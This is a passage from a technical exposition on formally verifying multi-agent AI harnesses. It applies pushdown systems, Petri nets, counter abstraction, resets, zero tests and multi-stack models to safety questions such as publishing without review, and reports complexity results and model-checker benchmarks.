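*Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems*, by Esparza, Hansel and colleagues, gives an implementation whose running time grows in proportion to the number of harness rules times the square of the number of automaton nodes. With 100 nodes and 10,000 rules, it takes on the order of 100 million operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The danger is the number of control states, which doubles with every shared yes/no mark.

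Program analysts use a closely related method called summarization. For each kind of agent, a summary records which values the shared data can have when the agent returns, given the values it had when the agent started. The analysis begins with agents that return without calling another agent. At each call, it uses the summaries found so far to skip from the call to the return, and it repeats this until no summary changes.

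In the repaired example, if a working agent gets a review and publishes, it returns with mark r. If it starts a subagent first, the mark is r when the subagent returns. The agent then merges, goes back to work with mark u, and can again return only with r. The summary is therefore "a working agent returns with mark r", however deeply subagents are nested. This summary is the edge u –W→ r from the saturation method.

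Alur and colleagues note that summaries show which control points are reachable, but not with which stacks. Saturation keeps the stacks, so the bad set can refer to them. For example, a verifier could check whether an agent can publish without an agent of type "approved by a person" anywhere below it in the stack.

Summaries also show which designs are quick to check. For each kind of agent, take the number of ways to enter it or the number of ways to return from it, whichever is smaller, and let *θ* be the largest of these numbers. According to Alur and colleagues, checking reachability takes time proportional to the size of the system times *θ*². If subagents report only "pass" or "fail" to the harness and don't change the rest of the shared data, the time grows linearly with the size of the system. Free text in the report doesn't increase this time if only the language model reads it.

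Both methods have long been used to check ordinary software. The checker Bebop uses summaries inside SLAM, a tool that verifies C programs, and Moped has used saturation to check Linux drivers.

### Questions beyond reachability

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how events follow one another in a single run, for example "the lead eventually publishes". A checker turns the negation of the formula into a finite automaton, combines it with the pushdown system and looks for an infinite run that violates the formula. Such a run exists if the system can reach some head, pass through an accepting state of the formula's automaton, and return to the same head, possibly with more symbols below it. The symbols below the head cannot affect the steps in between, so the system can repeat those steps forever.

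The publishing example has such a loop. Rule 1 leads from (u, W) to (u, WD), which has the same head, so an arbitrary model can keep starting subagents and never publish. The property "the lead eventually publishes" therefore fails even for the repaired harness. To prove it, a verifier has to assume that the model stops delegating at some point.

Bouajjani and colleagues prove that checking LTL takes exponential time in the worst case, but that for a fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the pushdown system. This is tolerable because formulas are usually short. Branching-time logics can express statements about what remains possible, such as "from every reachable configuration, some continuation lets a person cancel". Checking them is also decidable, but Esparza and colleagues note that for CTL, a common one, the problem is complete for exponential time even when the formula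 is fixed, though the time then grows exponentially only in the number of control states.

No algorithm can tell for every pair of pushdown systems whether they produce the same sequences of visible actions, even though each system has only one stack. A developer who rewrites a harness therefore has no general method for confirming that the old and new versions allow the same sequences of tool calls.

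Comparing two pushdown systems becomes decidable if the log also records when each subagent starts and returns. Alur and colleagues call such a log a nested word. The comparison is otherwise difficult because the two stacks can grow and shrink at different times, but the recorded calls and returns force them to grow and shrink together. These records also make it possible to check that an agent that edits a draft gets it reviewed before that same agent returns, even if it starts others in between. LTL cannot express this property because it cannot match each call to its own return. Comparing two systems on nested words takes at most exponential time. The comparison is stricter, though, because it treats two harnesses as different if they make the same tool calls but divide them differently among subagents.

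### Can checking be faster than cubic?

With a fixed stack alphabet, the standard algorithms take time proportional to *n*³ for *n* control states, and the best known improvement only divides this by log *n*. *Pushdown Model Checking Above the Cubic Bottleneck* (Balasubramanian, Chistikov and Majumdar, 2026) studies the case where several finite automata together describe the forbidden behaviour. One example is the rule that a program must drop root privileges from all its user IDs before making certain system calls, which uses one automaton for the calls and one for each user ID. An agent system with several credentials would need a similar set of automata.

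The known method combines all the machines into one large pushdown system. For *k* machines with up to *n* states each and a fixed-size input alphabet, the running time grows as *n*^(3*k*). With 20 states per machine, *n*^(3*k*) is 8,000 for the pushdown system alone, 64 million with one automaton added, and 512 billion with two.

Balasubramanian and colleagues show that doing much better would mean a breakthrough in finding cliques, which are groups of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. The simplest case is a triangle. In a graph with nodes numbered from 0 to *n*−1, a machine can choose a node *a* and push *a* symbols onto its stack. It then moves to a neighbour *b* of *a*, to a neighbour *c* of *b*, and to a neighbour *d* of *c*, and pops *d* symbols. The stack ends up exactly empty only if *d* = *a*, in which case *a*, *b* and *c* form a triangle. A much faster way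 to check the machine would therefore be a faster way to find triangles.

Balasubramanian and colleagues extend this construction to cliques of 3*k* nodes. If a standard hypothesis about cliques is true, no algorithm that avoids fast matrix multiplication can improve substantially on the known method when the alphabet may grow with the machines. This holds even if every machine is deterministic and the stack is only a counter. For a fixed alphabet, they prove a weaker bound, with exponent 3(*k*−1).

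For algorithms that use fast matrix multiplication, the bound depends on *ω*, the smallest exponent for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that *ω* is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes this result as the answer to a central mystery of algorithms since the late 1960s. For a single pushdown system, the clique hypothesis therefore rules out exponents below 2.25, while the known algorithms have exponent 3. When the stack is only a counter, an algorithm with exponent *ω* exists, so the gap closes. The publishing example is such a case, because its stack holds only D's below the top.

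*Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) proves, without assuming any hypothesis, that no deterministic Turing machine with several tapes can decide reachability in time *N*^(2−*ε*) for any *ε* above zero, where *N* is the length of the input. The theorem doesn't exclude a faster program on real hardware, because ordinary computers can jump to any memory address and tape machines can't. Someone checking a harness will gain more from removing shared marks than from waiting for a better algorithm.

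### Adding probabilities

Treating each choice as arbitrary gives no estimate of how likely a violation is. If the verifier assigns a probability to each choice, the result is a probabilistic pushdown automaton. Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari (2025) built POPACheck, the first full model checker for these automata.

The difficulty is that some calls may never return. Suppose an agent returns at once with probability 1−*p*, and otherwise starts two subagents of the same kind, one after the other, and then returns. If *x* is the probability that the agent ever returns, then *x* = (1−*p*) + *p*·*x*², because both subagents have to return. For *p* = 0.6 the solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is correct, so a third of all runs never end. Larger systems lead to thousands of interdependent equations of this kind.

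POPACheck must determine whether each return probability is exactly 1. It first computes a numerical upper bound, and if the bound is below 1, so is the probability. Otherwise it tests whether the expected time to return is finite, which implies that the call returns with probability 1. If that test fails, the tool gives no answer.

Pontiggia and colleagues tested POPACheck on three recursive programs with a one-hour limit. One models two people who want to meet in town but can't communicate, so each simulates the other's reasoning, to any depth. Both prefer one location with probability 0.55, and POPACheck computes a probability of about 0.61 that the first person ends up choosing it. The other two programs model a game of tic-tac-toe and the spread of a virus.

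| Program | States | Equations for return probabilities | Numerical method | General solver Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in town | 311 | 1,230 | 0.03 s | timed out |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1,780 | 3,443 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Virus | 427 | 21,211 | 0.38 s | timed out |

Checking temporal properties was much harder than computing the return probabilities. For the meeting program, computing a property's exact probability could involve hundreds of thousands of equations, and the slowest such computation that finished took 86 seconds. For two of the four virus properties, the tool timed out computing the exact probability, although it had established within 15 minutes that neither holds with probability 1. Pontiggia and colleagues report that the tool handles up to a few million equations.

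These sizes would be enough for a modest harness, but the probabilities still have to be estimated. Frequencies measured on ordinary tasks could help estimate how often a workflow runs too deep or fails to finish. They would be a poor guide to how a model behaves when an attacker is using a web page to steer it, so the check with an arbitrary model remains safer for security properties.

### When one stack no longer fits

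In a pushdown system, only the top stack entry can act, and a call that has returned leaves nothing behind except its effect on the control state. Several common features of agent systems break these conditions, and a "safe" verdict then does not cover every real run.

The repaired publishing harness becomes unsafe if the lead starts its subagent in the background. The lead can get a review while the subagent is still running, which sets the mark to r and puts the lead in stage P. If the subagent then edits the shared draft, the mark returns to u, but the lead is still in stage P and publishes. The pushdown system misses this run because its lead cannot move until the subagent has ended. It also cannot model a subagent that outlives its parent, because the harness would have to remove the parent's stack entry from beneath the subagent's.

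The verifier can treat resuming a finished subagent as a new call if the caller waits for the resumed agent and the harness keeps no data about it that affects later permissions. The old conversation affects only the language model's output, which the verifier already treats as arbitrary. If the harness does keep such data, for example a record that this particular agent has read a password, the record must outlast the agent's stack entry. The control state can hold only a fixed number of these records.

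When sibling subagents run one after another, the control state can hold a message from one to the next if the message comes from a fixed set of values. Siblings that exchange messages while running at the same time each have their own call stack, and the algorithms in this section don't apply to systems with more than one stack.

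## Subagents that run in the background: checking with a Petri net

Subagents that run at the same time don't share one stack, so the saturation method no longer applies. A Petri net can model them if each has only finitely many states that matter to the harness, and if the harness treats all subagents in the same state alike. The checker then records only how many subagents are in each state, and these numbers may grow without limit. Background subagents that make waiting calls of their own don't fit this model because each needs its own stack. *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (Guttenberg, Keskin and Meyer, 2026) does prove, however, that reachability stays decidable with a single stack and any number of counters.

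### Counting workers instead of tracking them

Suppose a lead agent can start any number of background workers that edit the same document. The harness has a single lock, which a worker takes before editing and releases afterwards. The harness treats each worker as either idle or editing.

With three workers, a checker can record "one editing, two idle" without recording which worker is editing, because the same steps are possible whichever worker it is, apart from which worker takes them. Geffroy, Leroux and Sutre (2016), in *Occam's Razor Applied to the Petri Net Coverability Problem*, call this counter abstraction and describe it as the classical way to analyse systems with unboundedly many processes. It also helps when the number of agents is fixed. For the first section's twenty agents with ten positions each, it reduces the 10^20 combinations to about 10 million.

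The resulting model is a Petri net. It has a finite set of places, which hold tokens, and a finite set of transitions. A marking gives the number of tokens in each place. Each transition *t* removes *in*(*p*) tokens from each place *p* and then adds *out*(*p*) tokens to it. The transition can happen only if every place *p* holds at least *in*(*p*) tokens. Papers on the computational complexity of checking often use an equivalent model, the vector addition system.

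For the shared document, a token in L means the lead is running, and a token in F means the lock is free. Each idle worker is a token in I, and each editing worker is a token in E.

| Transition | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| spawn | L | L, I |
| acquire | I, F | E |
| release | E | I, F |

The net starts in the marking {L, F}, with one token in L and one in F. Spawn removes the lead's token and puts it back, so it can happen only while the lead is running, and the lead keeps running afterward. Other shared data can be modeled the same way, with one place for each value and a single token in the place for the current value.

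### Two questions about a net

Reachability is the question of whether some run leads to exactly a given marking. Coverability is the question of whether some run leads to a marking with at least as many tokens in every place as the given one. The two take very different amounts of computation, so it helps to decide early which one a property requires. In the table below, P means that the lead is publishing, D means that it has finished, and R holds reports that nobody has read.

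| Question about the harness | Marking | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Can two workers edit at once? | at least {2E} | coverability |
| Can the lead publish while a worker edits? | at least {P, E} | coverability |
| Can the lead finish while a report is still unread? | at least {D, R} | coverability |
| Can everything finish, with the lock free and nothing left over? | exactly {D, F} | reachability |

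Whether two agents can edit at once is a coverability question, because the violation doesn't depend on how many other workers there are. The property that nothing is left over requires certain places to be empty, which coverability cannot express.

### Searching backwards from two editors

The lock example has infinitely many reachable markings, so the checker starts from the bad situation and works backwards, as in the saturation method. Every marking that covers {2E} is bad. For each transition, the checker computes the smallest marking from which that transition leads to a bad one. To reach at least *m* by a transition, place *p* needs

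> *in*(*p*) + max(0, *m*(*p*) − *out*(*p*))

tokens beforehand. For example, acquire adds one token to E, so before it happens there must already be one token in E, plus the I and F that it removes. This gives {I, F, E}. Undoing release from {2E} gives {3E}, which adds nothing because it already covers {2E}. The same holds for undoing spawn, which gives {L, 2E}.

| Round | New marking | Obtained from | By undoing |
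|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {I, F, E} | {2E} | acquire |
| 2 | {L, F, E} | {I, F, E} | spawn |
| 2 | {2I, 2F} | {I, F, E} | acquire |
| 3 | {L, I, 2F} | {2I, 2F} | spawn |
| 4 | {L, 2F} | {L, I, 2F} | spawn |
| 5 | none | | |

In round 4, {L, 2F} replaces {L, I, 2F}, because every marking that covers the larger one also covers the smaller one. The search ends with five minimal markings: {2E}, {I, F, E}, {2I, 2F}, {L, F, E} and {L, 2F}. A run can reach a state where two workers edit at once only from a marking that covers one of these five. The starting marking {L, F} has no editing worker and only one lock token, so it covers none of them. The harness is therefore safe for any number of workers.

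Now suppose the harness frees the lock when a worker has held it for too long, assuming the worker has crashed. If the worker is only slow, it continues to edit. This adds a transition, timeout, that removes E and adds E and F. Undoing timeout from {I, F, E} gives {I, E}. Undoing acquire from there gives {2I, F}, and undoing spawn twice gives {L, I, F} and then {L, F}, which is the start, so the harness is unsafe. A test with one worker could not find this violation, in which the lead starts two workers, one takes the lock, the timeout frees it, and the other takes it while the first is still editing.

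### Why the search always stops

The search stops because, by Dickson's lemma, every infinite sequence of markings over a finite set of places contains a marking that covers an earlier one. The lemma holds because every infinite sequence of non-negative whole numbers has an infinite subsequence that never decreases. We can therefore pick an infinite subsequence of markings in which the number of tokens in the first place never decreases, then pick one within it for the second place, and so on through all the places. In the final subsequence, every marking covers the ones before it.

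The search only adds a marking if it covers none of those found so far. By the lemma, it can't do this forever.

An order in which every infinite sequence contains such a pair is a well-quasi-order. The search also requires monotonicity, meaning that additional tokens never block a transition, and a way to compute the smallest predecessors, such as the formula above. For agents, monotonicity means that one more idle worker never stops another worker from acting. Abdulla and colleagues in 1996, and Finkel and Schnoebelen in 2001, developed this into a general theory of well-structured transition systems. Coverability is decidable for any system with these properties, including some more powerful than Petri nets.

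### What an answer costs

Karp and Miller showed in 1969 that coverability is decidable, but their algorithm can take Ackermannian time. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete. Lipton proved in 1976 that some nets require exponential space, and Rackoff proved in 1978 that exponential space is always enough (Schmitz and Schütze 2023, *On the Length of Strongly Monotone Descending Chains over $\mathbb{N}^d$*).

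Lipton showed that a net of size *n*² can simulate a counter that counts up to 2^(2^*n*), according to *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014). Rackoff showed that if a covering run exists, the shortest one has at most doubly exponential length. A program can therefore guess the run step by step in exponential space, storing only the current marking and the number of steps so far. Checking a crowd of identical processes that share variables and a lock, as in the example, also takes exponential space.

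The running time depends most on the number of places. Schmitz and Schütze prove that the backward search on a net with *d* places takes time *n*^(2^O(*d*)), where *n* is the size of the net with all numbers written in unary. This is polynomial for a fixed number of places, but each additional place can multiply the exponent by a constant. A substantially faster algorithm would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Merging worker states that the harness doesn't distinguish is therefore worthwhile, because it reduces the number of places.

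Reachability is far harder. It has been known to be decidable since the early 1980s, and many researchers believed that it was EXPSPACE-complete too, until *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) disproved this. Leroux and Schmitz proved in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) that Ackermannian time is enough to decide it. Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved the matching lower bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), as did Leroux independently the same year. This is the question about counters from the first section, where its running time was compared to the Ackermann function.

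For a fixed number *d* of counters, the exact complexity is still unknown. *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) gives the best known lower and upper bounds, roughly levels *d*/2 and *d* of a hierarchy of fast-growing functions. Level 3 already contains towers of exponentials whose height grows with the input, so a better bound is unlikely to help anyone checking a harness.

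### How the tools do on real nets

Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to typical nets, many of which can be checked with simple arithmetic. In the lock example, if a run uses acquire *a* times and release *r* times, then F holds 1 − *a* + *r* tokens and E holds *a* − *r*. The two always add up to 1, so E can never hold 2, and no search is necessary. This calculation, called the state equation, ignores the order of the steps, so it over-approximates the reachable states. It can prove safety, but a solution doesn't prove that a matching run exists.

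Geffroy and colleagues use the state equation to discard markings during the backward search. They tested their tool, ICover, on 176 coverability questions, most of them from multi-threaded C programs, Erlang programs and communication protocols, with a limit of 2,000 seconds each. An earlier tool, QCover, proved safety in 106 of the 115 safe cases but found the violation in only 37 of the 61 unsafe ones. ICover found one more violation than QCover and took about half as long on the questions QCover could answer.

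A forward search does better on unsafe nets. *Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (Blondin, Haase and Offtermatt, 2020) describes a search that uses the state equation to estimate how many steps remain to the target, and always explores the most promising marking next. With ten minutes per net, its tool, FastForward, was the only one tested that found the violations in all 61 unsafe nets. The search may never stop on a safe net, so it makes sense to run it alongside a backward search. The unsafe nets have a median of 87 places, and the largest has 2,826 places and 27,370 transitions. A harness model with a few dozen places would be small by comparison, although none of these nets came from an agent system and size alone doesn't determine difficulty.

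In practice, no tool can decide exact reachability for every net with unbounded counters, so questions such as whether everything can finish with nothing left over may go unanswered. FastForward can find a run if one exists, and the state equation can often show that none does. Blondin and colleagues also tried KReach, which implements a complete algorithm, but it timed out on every instance, even with more time.

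The tools are much stronger on nets with finitely many markings, such as those that model harnesses with a cap on the number of running agents. In the annual Model Checking Contest, tools get 30 or 60 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's contest had 1,953 instances, with 32 reachability formulas for each. Tapaal answered 60,138 of these 62,496 formulas, about 96 percent, and the organisers rated its answers 100 percent reliable. Another participant, SMPT, can produce a certificate for its verdict (Amat and Dal Zilio, 2023, *SMPT*). For a security property this may matter more than speed, since the verifier then doesn't have to trust the checker.

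### Three meanings of "wait for all"

Designers often want the lead to wait until all the workers have reported. A harness can implement this in several ways, and a small change in the waiting rule can determine whether a verification algorithm exists.

If the lead waits for a fixed number of reports, say five, an ordinary transition removes five tokens. The harness may instead hand over every report that has arrived and leave the inbox empty. This is a reset, a transition that removes all the tokens from a place. The harness may also check that no worker of a certain kind is still outstanding before it allows the next step. This is a zero test, which a plain Petri net can't express.

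### Zero tests and Minsky machines

Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a finite program with only two counters can carry out any computation, if it can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. A harness can run such a program with two kinds of workers, A and B, using the number of outstanding workers of each kind as a counter. A worker is outstanding until the lead collects its report, so starting a worker adds one and collecting its report subtracts one. The lead's stage is the current line of the program, and at each stage the harness refuses every action except the one the program requires.

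| Program | Harness |
|---|---|
| add 1 to *x*, go to line *j* | the lead starts an A-worker and moves to stage *j* |
| if *x* = 0, go to line *j* | if no A-worker is outstanding, the lead moves to stage *j* |
| if *x* > 0, subtract 1, go to line *k* | the lead collects one A-worker's report and moves to stage *k* |

The B-workers represent the other counter, *y*, in the same way. An arbitrary model can stop the run early, but it can't make the program execute incorrectly. The lead can therefore reach the stage "stop" if and only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Reaching "stop" only requires a single token in one place, so even coverability is undecidable for such harnesses.

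Two counters are enough because one number can encode several numbers. For example, *x* = 12 = 2² × 3 stores the pair (2, 1) in its exponents. To add 1 to the second number, the program multiplies *x* by 3. The lead starts three B-workers for each A-worker it collects, until no A-worker is left. Then it replaces the 36 = 2² × 3² B-workers with A-workers, one at a time. The zero test forces the lead to finish each multiplication. Without it, the lead could stop after collecting ten of the twelve A-workers, and the stored pair would be wrong.

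Reachability stays decidable if only one counter has a zero test, however many ordinary counters the net has. Klaus Reinhardt proved this in 2008, and extended it to several tested counters if the harness always tests them in a nested way. For example, the harness may test whether any reviewers are outstanding, and whether any reviewers or writers are outstanding, but it may not test for outstanding writers separately. A designer who needs two tests can sometimes rephrase them to fit this pattern.

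### Resets

*Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a reset as part of a transition. The transition removes its input tokens, then empties certain places, then adds its output tokens. Resets are typically used for cancellation, where one step stops every worker on a task.

Coverability remains decidable, because extra tokens still never block a step. The backward search needs only one new rule. If the later marking requires more tokens in an emptied place than the step adds there, the step can't have led to it. Otherwise, the earlier marking needs only the tokens that the step removes from that place. The worst case is much slower, though, since the search can take Ackermannian time.

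A practical way for a verifier to handle zero tests is to replace each one with a reset. A reset changes nothing when the counter is zero, so the model still includes every real run. It is also more precise than a model that drops the test. Suppose workers can edit only while the lead is in stage W, and the harness lets the lead move from W to the publishing stage P only if nobody is editing. The bad situation is {P, E}, where the lead is publishing while a worker is editing.

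If the verifier drops the test, undoing the move to P gives {W, E}, undoing an edit gives {W, I}, and undoing a spawn gives {W}. This is the start, so the checker reports a false alarm. If the move to P empties E instead, {P, E} has no predecessor through that move, since E would be empty right after it. The search ends with {P, E}, {W, P} and {2W}. The start {W} covers none of them, which proves the harness safe.

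Reachability, however, becomes undecidable with resets. The proof reuses the two-counter program, but instead of testing that no A-worker is outstanding, the harness empties place A, and it does the same for B. Another place, T, gains a token whenever a worker starts and loses one whenever the lead collects a report. Resets don't change T, so it equals the number of outstanding workers as long as A and B are reset only when they are already empty. Resetting either one while it holds tokens makes T too high from then on, because every step that lowers T also removes a worker. After the program stops, the lead collects all the remaining reports. The net can then reach the marking with A, B and T all empty exactly if every reset was of an already empty place, meaning the simulation was correct throughout.

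Developers of business software have long asked whether a process can always still finish properly, whatever has happened so far. For a job that starts with one token, Blondin and colleagues call this property 1-soundness. It requires that every reachable marking can still lead to one token in the final place and none elsewhere. This is useful for agents too, because it rules out jobs that get stuck with workers left over. Checking 1-soundness is EXPSPACE-complete for nets without resets and undecidable for nets with them.

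In one of their examples, a single job always finishes properly but two simultaneous jobs may not. One job's cancel step empties places that both jobs use, so the second job disappears and only one token ever reaches the final place. The same could happen in a harness that serves two users from one pool of workers. Their algorithm for nets with resets always stops and correctly reports either that a single job can always finish properly or that some number of simultaneous jobs cannot always do so. When both are true, it may report either. In the worst case it takes too much computation to be practical, and they leave open whether it is fast enough on real workflows.

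### Crashes that leave no trace

Suppose a worker can crash without the harness noticing, so that it drops out of the count. Counters that can lose tokens at any time are called lossy, and these losses make verification easier. When a lossy harness tests whether any A-workers are outstanding, it can always find none, because all of them may have crashed just before. A zero test therefore has the same effect as a reset, and coverability is decidable again, even with two or more tested counters. Exact reachability is decidable too, since any surplus workers can crash.

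The harness can no longer guarantee that the two-counter program multiplies correctly. If two of the twelve A-workers vanish, the lead gets 30 B-workers instead of 36, and nothing in the harness reveals the mistake.

Whether a real harness is lossy depends on how it handles failures. According to Anthropic, when an API error ends a background subagent's run, Claude Code marks the subagent as failed and sends its parent a message with the error and the subagent's last output. In the net, this failure is an ordinary transition that turns a running worker into a report, so no token disappears. A harness that runs workers on other machines may get no message if a machine goes down.

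The verifier can assume losses in either case, because the lossy model includes the runs in which nothing gets lost. A safety proof for the lossy model therefore also covers the reliable harness. It does not cover a harness that reacts to suspected crashes, as in the timeout example, unless the model includes that reaction.

### Workers with names

Many harnesses let the lead address a particular worker, as Claude Code does when it resumes a finished subagent. Counting relies on workers being interchangeable, but it can still work here because the arbitrary model may address any worker. The net represents this as a transition that moves some worker from "finished" back to "running". Workers' names matter only if the harness compares them or the property depends on them.

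Suppose many workers each write a draft, each draft has its own reviewer, and the harness publishes a draft only when its reviewer has approved it. A net that counts two waiting drafts and one approval doesn't record which draft the approval belongs to. The verifier can give each name its own places if there are only a few fixed names, but if the lead can create new names without limit, the model needs tokens that carry names.

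In a Petri net with names (a *ν*-Petri net), a transition may require two tokens to have the same name and may create a token with a name that no other token has. It can't do anything else with names, such as check which of two names is older. In the example, publishing removes a draft token and an approval token with the same name.

A marking now has a row of counts for each name. One marking covers another if the names in the smaller marking can be matched to distinct names in the larger one whose counts are at least as high. This ordering is again a well-quasi-order, so the backward search works. Rosa-Velardo and de Frutos-Escrig prove in *Decision Problems for Petri Nets with Names* (2010) that one can decide coverability, whether the net has finitely many reachable markings, and whether all its runs end.

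Reachability is undecidable because fresh names can simulate resets. The harness gives all outstanding A-workers the same name and remembers it. When it needs to test that no A-workers are left, it switches to a new name instead. The lead can't collect workers that still have the old name, so a run can end with nothing left over only if there were no A-workers at each switch. Rosa-Velardo and de Frutos-Escrig show that reachability remains undecidable even if names in the target marking can be swapped for others.

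Lazić and Schmitz proved in 2016 that, with names, even coverability is complete for "double Ackermann" time, which is beyond the Ackermannian time needed with resets. Their proof analyses how long a shrinking sequence of sets of markings still considered safe can be. Schmitz and Schütze later sharpened this method for plain nets.

Often the verifier can avoid names. The property in the example concerns one draft at a time, so any violation involves a particular draft. The verifier can mark one draft, chosen arbitrarily when its worker starts, and give that draft and its reviewer separate places in the model, while counting all the others together. Every real violation then appears in a run where the marked draft goes wrong. The model needs at most twice as many places and remains an ordinary Petri net. The check may raise false alarms if the marked draft's safety depends on how the harness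 pairs other drafts with reviewers. Here it succeeds, because the harness publishes the marked draft only with the approval given to that draft.

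## Nested subagents that also run in parallel: where two call stacks meet

If background agents make nested calls to any depth and wait for each one to return, the harness has several stacks at once, and counters are no longer enough to model it. OpenAI's API feature for multiple agents allows this. If the harness limits the depth, each agent has only finitely many possible stacks, so a Petri net can still model the harness, though the net may need a great many places.

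When several agents each have an unbounded call stack, whether a verification algorithm exists depends on whether the agents can influence one another through the harness. The central negative result is in Ramalingam (2000), *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*, which proves that no tool that analyses a program without running it can be both context-sensitive and synchronization-sensitive, even for the simplest questions. A context-sensitive tool matches every return with the call it belongs to, and a synchronization-sensitive tool takes exact account of the order that waiting and signalling impose on parallel threads. *CUBA* (Wahl, 2018) draws the consequence that no complete method exists for deciding reachability when threads share memory and call procedures recursively, even with only two threads.

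### Two agents that must agree on every action

Suppose an author agent and an editor agent run in parallel, and the harness carries out an action only if both choose it. One agent writes the action into a shared slot, and the other must confirm it before either can continue. The possible actions are drafting (a), reviewing (b) and publishing (c) an item.

The author starts a subagent and waits. The subagent drafts one item, may start another subagent of the same kind and wait for it, and reviews one item before it returns. A chain of n subagents therefore produces n drafts followed by n reviews. After the chain returns, the author publishes any number of items, so the sequences have the form aⁿbⁿcᵐ, where a is a draft, b a review and c a publication.

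The editor first drafts as many items as it likes. It then starts a chain in which each subagent reviews one item on the way in and publishes one on the way out, which gives aᵐbⁿcⁿ. If both agents finish, they have agreed on a sequence that has both forms, so it must be aⁿbⁿcⁿ. For *n* = 2, the numbers of unfinished subagents change like this:

| Agreed action | draft | draft | review | review | publish | publish |
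|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's unfinished subagents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor's unfinished subagents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single stack can't enforce this pattern. It can store the number of drafts, but checking the number of reviews against it empties the stack, leaving nothing to compare with the number of publications.

The same slot works for any pair of context-free languages, which are the sets of words that a machine with one stack can produce. For each language, the verifier builds an agent that produces its words, and the harness makes the two agents agree on every letter. Both agents can finish if and only if the languages share a word. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of context-free languages, so none can decide reachability for every such harness.

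The reason is that each stack can check the steps the other misses. The run of any Turing machine M can be written as a list of configurations C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, with the odd-numbered ones spelled backwards. The author starts one nested subagent for each symbol of C₀. The subagents return in reverse order, so each can compare its symbol with the matching one in the reversed C₁. Successive configurations differ only near the machine's head, and finitely many rules can handle the difference. The author then compares C₂ with C₃, C₄ with C₅ and so on, while the editor compares C₁ with C₂, C₃ with C₄ and so on, and together they check every step.

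If the harness also checks that the list begins with M's starting configuration and ends with a halting one, both agents can finish only if M halts. An arbitrary model may output the wrong symbols, but then a comparison fails and the run gets stuck. The shared slot never holds more than one letter, so reachability is undecidable even without an unbounded queue or file.

### Do agents with separate stacks compose?

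This example settles a claim by Koohestani and colleagues. They state that several Context-Free Agents together still belong to the Context-Free class if each uses its own stack and the scheduler, the part of the harness that selects which agent acts next, has finitely many states.

The author and the editor meet both conditions, since the scheduler only has to store the letter in the slot and whether the other agent has confirmed it. If the claim were true, their joint traces would form a context-free set. That set would still be context-free if we kept only the traces in which both agents finish and deleted everything except the confirmed actions. But the result is the set of strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which isn't context-free, so the claim is false.

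The standard product construction works if at most one agent has an unbounded stack, because the control state can hold the states of all the others. A lead agent with deeply nested waiting calls can therefore run beside a fixed number of agents that make no nested calls, and the whole system is still one pushdown system.

With several stacks, reachability remains easy to check if the scheduler can pick any agent at any time and nothing an agent does changes what the harness allows the others to do. A combination of stages is then reachable exactly if each agent can reach its own stage when running alone, so the checker can apply the saturation method to each agent separately.

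The claim about traces is too strong even here. Suppose one agent produces aⁿbⁿ and an independent one produces cᵐdᵐ. Their interleavings include aⁿcᵐbⁿdᵐ, where one stack can't match both counts because they cross. The claim holds as stated if each agent finishes before the next starts, since the agents can then use the same stack in turn.

Agents can pass information through anything the harness reads, such as a "reviewed" mark, a task's status, or a lock, but messages that only the language model reads don't count. Locks alone make reachability undecidable for two recursive agents, though it is decidable if every agent releases its locks in the reverse of the order it took them.

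### No communication after the start

A harness with any number of nested agents can be modelled as a dynamic pushdown network if the agents don't affect one another once they have started. Each agent in the network has its own control state and stack, and a step may start a new agent. *Regular Symbolic Analysis of Dynamic Networks of Pushdown Systems* (Bouajjani, Müller-Olm and Touili, 2005) showed that reachability is decidable for these networks, but that the direction of the search matters.

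A configuration is now a list of agents, each with its stage and its stack. Suppose an agent starts one background agent every time it makes a nested call. After *n* calls there are *n* background agents and *n* stack entries, and no finite automaton can check that the two numbers are equal. The set of configurations reachable from the start is therefore not regular in general. Searching backwards avoids the problem, because the set of configurations that can reach a regular set is always regular.

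The backward search extends the saturation method. When a rule starts a new agent, the method adds an edge only if the automaton can read the new agent and then the old one. As with one stack, the method adds edges but no nodes, so the running time stays polynomial. The bad set can refer to several agents at once, for example "two agents anywhere in the list are publishing". *Dynamic Pushdown Networks* proves the algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, which also generates executable code for it.

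The publishing harness fits this model only when every agent has its own draft and mark. If agents share a mark, the verifier can still use the model by assuming that any test of the mark can succeed or fail, but this over-approximation will almost certainly produce false alarms for properties that depend on the mark.

A lead that checks whether its subagents have finished needs a slightly more expressive model. Atig, Bouajjani and Qadeer (2011), in *Context-Bounded Analysis For Concurrent Programs With Dynamic Creation of Threads*, mention an extension of these networks in which a process may read the control states of the processes it created directly. *Static Analysis of Multithreaded Recursive Programs Communicating via Rendez-vous* (2019) combines starting threads with rendezvous, where two threads take a step together, and this makes reachability undecidable again. The paper proposes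 relaxing the rendezvous conditions, searching the larger set of runs, and tightening the conditions step by step if the search finds a false alarm.

### Groups that split and rejoin

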